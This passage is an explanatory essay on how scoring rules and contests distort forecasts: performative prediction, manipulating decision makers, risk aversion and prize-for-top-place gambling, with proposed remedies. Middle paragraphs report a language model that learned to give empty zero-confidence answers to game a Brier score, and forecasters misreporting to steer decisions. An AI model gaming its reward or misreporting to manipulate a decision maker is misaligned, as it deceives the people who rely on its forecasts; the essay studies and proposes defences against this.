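For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable scoring rule can bring the best forecast as close to accurate as one likes, provided the forecast's influence on the event has a known limit. Every rule with this guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially, so the penalty for a small error depends heavily on where the forecast lies. In the example with s = 0.7, an exponential rule can make the best forecast 0.70 and the resulting probability 0.69, but it then penalizes a small error near 2/3 about 117,000 times as heavily as the same error near one half. With three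 or more outcomes, no proper rule can provide the guarantee.

Requiring accurate forecasts would not solve everything either. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate, because each produces the probability it states. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster restricted to accurate forecasts would still be choosing whether the bank was likely to survive, and the best and worst cases for the bank's customers would receive the same expected score.

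Oesterheld and colleagues favour remedies that change the learning procedure. Suppose a developer publishes forecasts of 0.5, finds that 55% of the events happen, and retrains the model to say 0.55. In the next round, 58.5% of the events happen, and with repeated retraining the forecasts approach 2/3. Each round of training treats the recorded outcomes as fixed, so the model isn't rewarded for changing them. Prediction markets also give nearly accurate forecasts if each trader has little effect on the price.

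Ordinary training on past events has this safe form. When Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasting model, they scored all eight sampled forecasts for a question on the same outcome, so no forecast could score better by changing that outcome. The danger would come from reinforcement learning that publishes each forecast and then scores it on what follows. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists other ways the danger could arise, including a model that searches for the forecast with the best expected score, and competition between models in which those with the best records survive.

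Language models have shown similar behaviour. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty answers with zero confidence, which made its failure perfectly predictable. That model influenced the outcome through its answer. The evidence on influence through the forecast itself consists of proofs and toy simulations. In one set of 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and randomly generated influence, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities.

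A single forecast can affect the outcome by changing what people do. Asking the forecaster what would happen under each available action removes that influence, but creates an incentive to misreport in order to change which action is chosen. Hudson repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm in which one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker picks the first action, and the expected log score is 0.693 (lower is better). If the forecaster claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker picks the second, which halves the chance of success but improves the forecaster's expected score to 0.562.

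Hudson proposes asking two forecasters and giving each one its own score minus the other's. A more predictable action then raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the decision maker toward it. Suppose the decision maker judges each action by the more favourable of its two forecasts. If one forecaster tells the same lie while the other is honest, the decision maker still picks the first action, and the liar's score is worse than the other's by 0.223. The main theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. In a toy environment, training on the difference in scores prevented manipulation and removed it from models that had already learned it.

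*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation.

### Reporters who dislike risk

A risk-averse person accepts a lower average payment in return for a steadier one. An honest report of 0.9 usually earns a high payment but occasionally a very low one. Moving the report toward 0.5 works like insurance, because it reduces the high payment slightly and raises the low one considerably.

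Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that this happens under every smooth proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike. A risk-averse reporter with a belief strictly between 0.5 and 1 states a number between 0.5 and that belief, and greater risk aversion moves it closer to 0.5. For payments of a + b ln q, where q is now the probability given to what happened, and a standard form of risk aversion with strength α, the best report satisfies

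q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power 1/(1 + αb).

When αb = 1, a person who believes 0.9 states 0.75. Cutting the payments to a tenth of their size raises the report to 0.88. But for people with other attitudes to risk, smaller payments can make no difference or even widen the gap between belief and report.

A more general remedy is to let the score set the chance of winning a fixed prize. Suppose that chance is 1 − (q − y)². A person who believes 0.9 then expects to win with probability 0.91 by reporting honestly and 0.8875 by stating 0.75. Since the only possible results are winning and losing, a higher chance of winning is better however much the person dislikes risk. (This assumes that people weigh probabilities as expected-utility theory requires.)

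This does not automatically carry over to a trained model. Reinforcement learning that maximises average reward counts gains and losses in proportion to their size, so steadier rewards have no advantage over more variable ones with the same average. An equivalent effect appears only if the developer applies a nonlinear function to the score before averaging it, and some functions, such as tanh, push reports toward certainty instead of toward 0.5.

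A model could also learn to understate its confidence by imitating cautious human forecasters, but it would not be doing so in response to the score. The confidences that language models write tend to be too high anyway.

### Prizes for the top places

Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, its true probability is 0.7, and the best Brier score wins a prize. The forecaster who said 0.9 wins 70% of the time and the one who said 0.5 wins the other 30%. The honest forecaster, who said 0.7, never wins, despite having the best expected score.

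More questions weaken this effect, but the incentive to gamble remains. In a ten-question contest, stating 1 instead of an honest 0.5 on an even chance improves the forecaster's average score by 0.025 half the time and worsens it by 0.075 the other half. The gamble worsens the expected score, but it can still be worth taking for a forecaster who gets nothing for finishing sixth.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a ten-question contest 10,000 times. Ten skilled forecasters reported honestly, and ten equally skilled ones pushed all their forecasts slightly toward the extremes. Another five skilled forecasters took the question where their forecast was closest to 50% and randomly answered 0 or 1. The last ten were unskilled. The five who gambled this way reached the top five most often, and the honest skilled forecasters did so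 least often, behind even the unskilled group.

The gain from distorting a forecast can be modest. In another simulation, a forecaster who knew the exact distribution of each numerical answer competed against 30 others on five questions. Honest forecasts put this forecaster in the top three 13.5% of the time, and the best distortion tested raised that to 17.3%. That distortion was the best of many, each tested in 5,000 simulated contests, so luck probably explains part of the difference. The incentive to distort a single forecast was much weaker after about ten questions.

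Adding questions helps much less when the outcomes depend on a shared event. *Pitfalls* gives the example of forecasting American politics before a presidential election. Suppose a benchmark has hundreds of questions, each with a 90% chance of "yes" if the first candidate wins and 10% if the second does, and both candidates are equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 0.5 throughout and scores about 0.25. A forecaster who assumes the first candidate will win says 0.9 throughout and scores about 0.09 if that is right and 0.73 if it is wrong. The average of 0.41 is much worse than 0.25, but this forecaster still beats every honest rival half the time, no matter how many questions there are.

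Some human forecasters deliberately shape their answers to maximise their chance of winning a contest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* quotes the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted doing so. It is unclear whether current language models do the same, and their forecasts are often too inconsistent with one another to amount to a coordinated bet. But the effect can appear without any strategy. If a developer tests many models with different biases and keeps the top scorer, that model may have won because its overconfidence happened to favour the outcomes that occurred.

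Training can contain a similar contest. A developer might sample several forecasts of each event, keep the one that scored best, and train the model to imitate it. If the samples are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and 0.7 is the honest forecast, it will never be kept, because 0.9 scores best when the event happens and 0.5 scores best when it doesn't. The developer can avoid this by averaging the scores over many events before selecting, provided the events are not closely related.

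For contests with a single prize, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) proposes a lottery. Each forecaster's chance of winning depends on their own proper score minus the average score of the others, so they maximise it by reporting honestly. With two forecasters, each one's chance could be one half plus half the amount by which their Brier reward exceeds the other's. The reward is 1 − (q − y)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 0.7 has a 0.52 chance of beating one who says 0.9. If the prize simply went to the better score, the honest forecaster's chance would be 0.30.

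An advantage of two percentage points gives forecasters little incentive to improve, a weakness that Sempere and Lawsen recognise in lotteries with nearly equal chances. They also warn that rewarding relative accuracy discourages forecasters from sharing what they know. One leading forecaster reported commenting less for this reason. The same problem could arise in Hudson's scheme if the competing models were supposed to exchange evidence.

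For choosing a model, *Pitfalls* recommends testing candidates over several separate periods. An election that is uncertain at the start of one period will be settled by the start of the next, so a model that came first by guessing the winner will have to succeed again on questions where that guess no longer helps.
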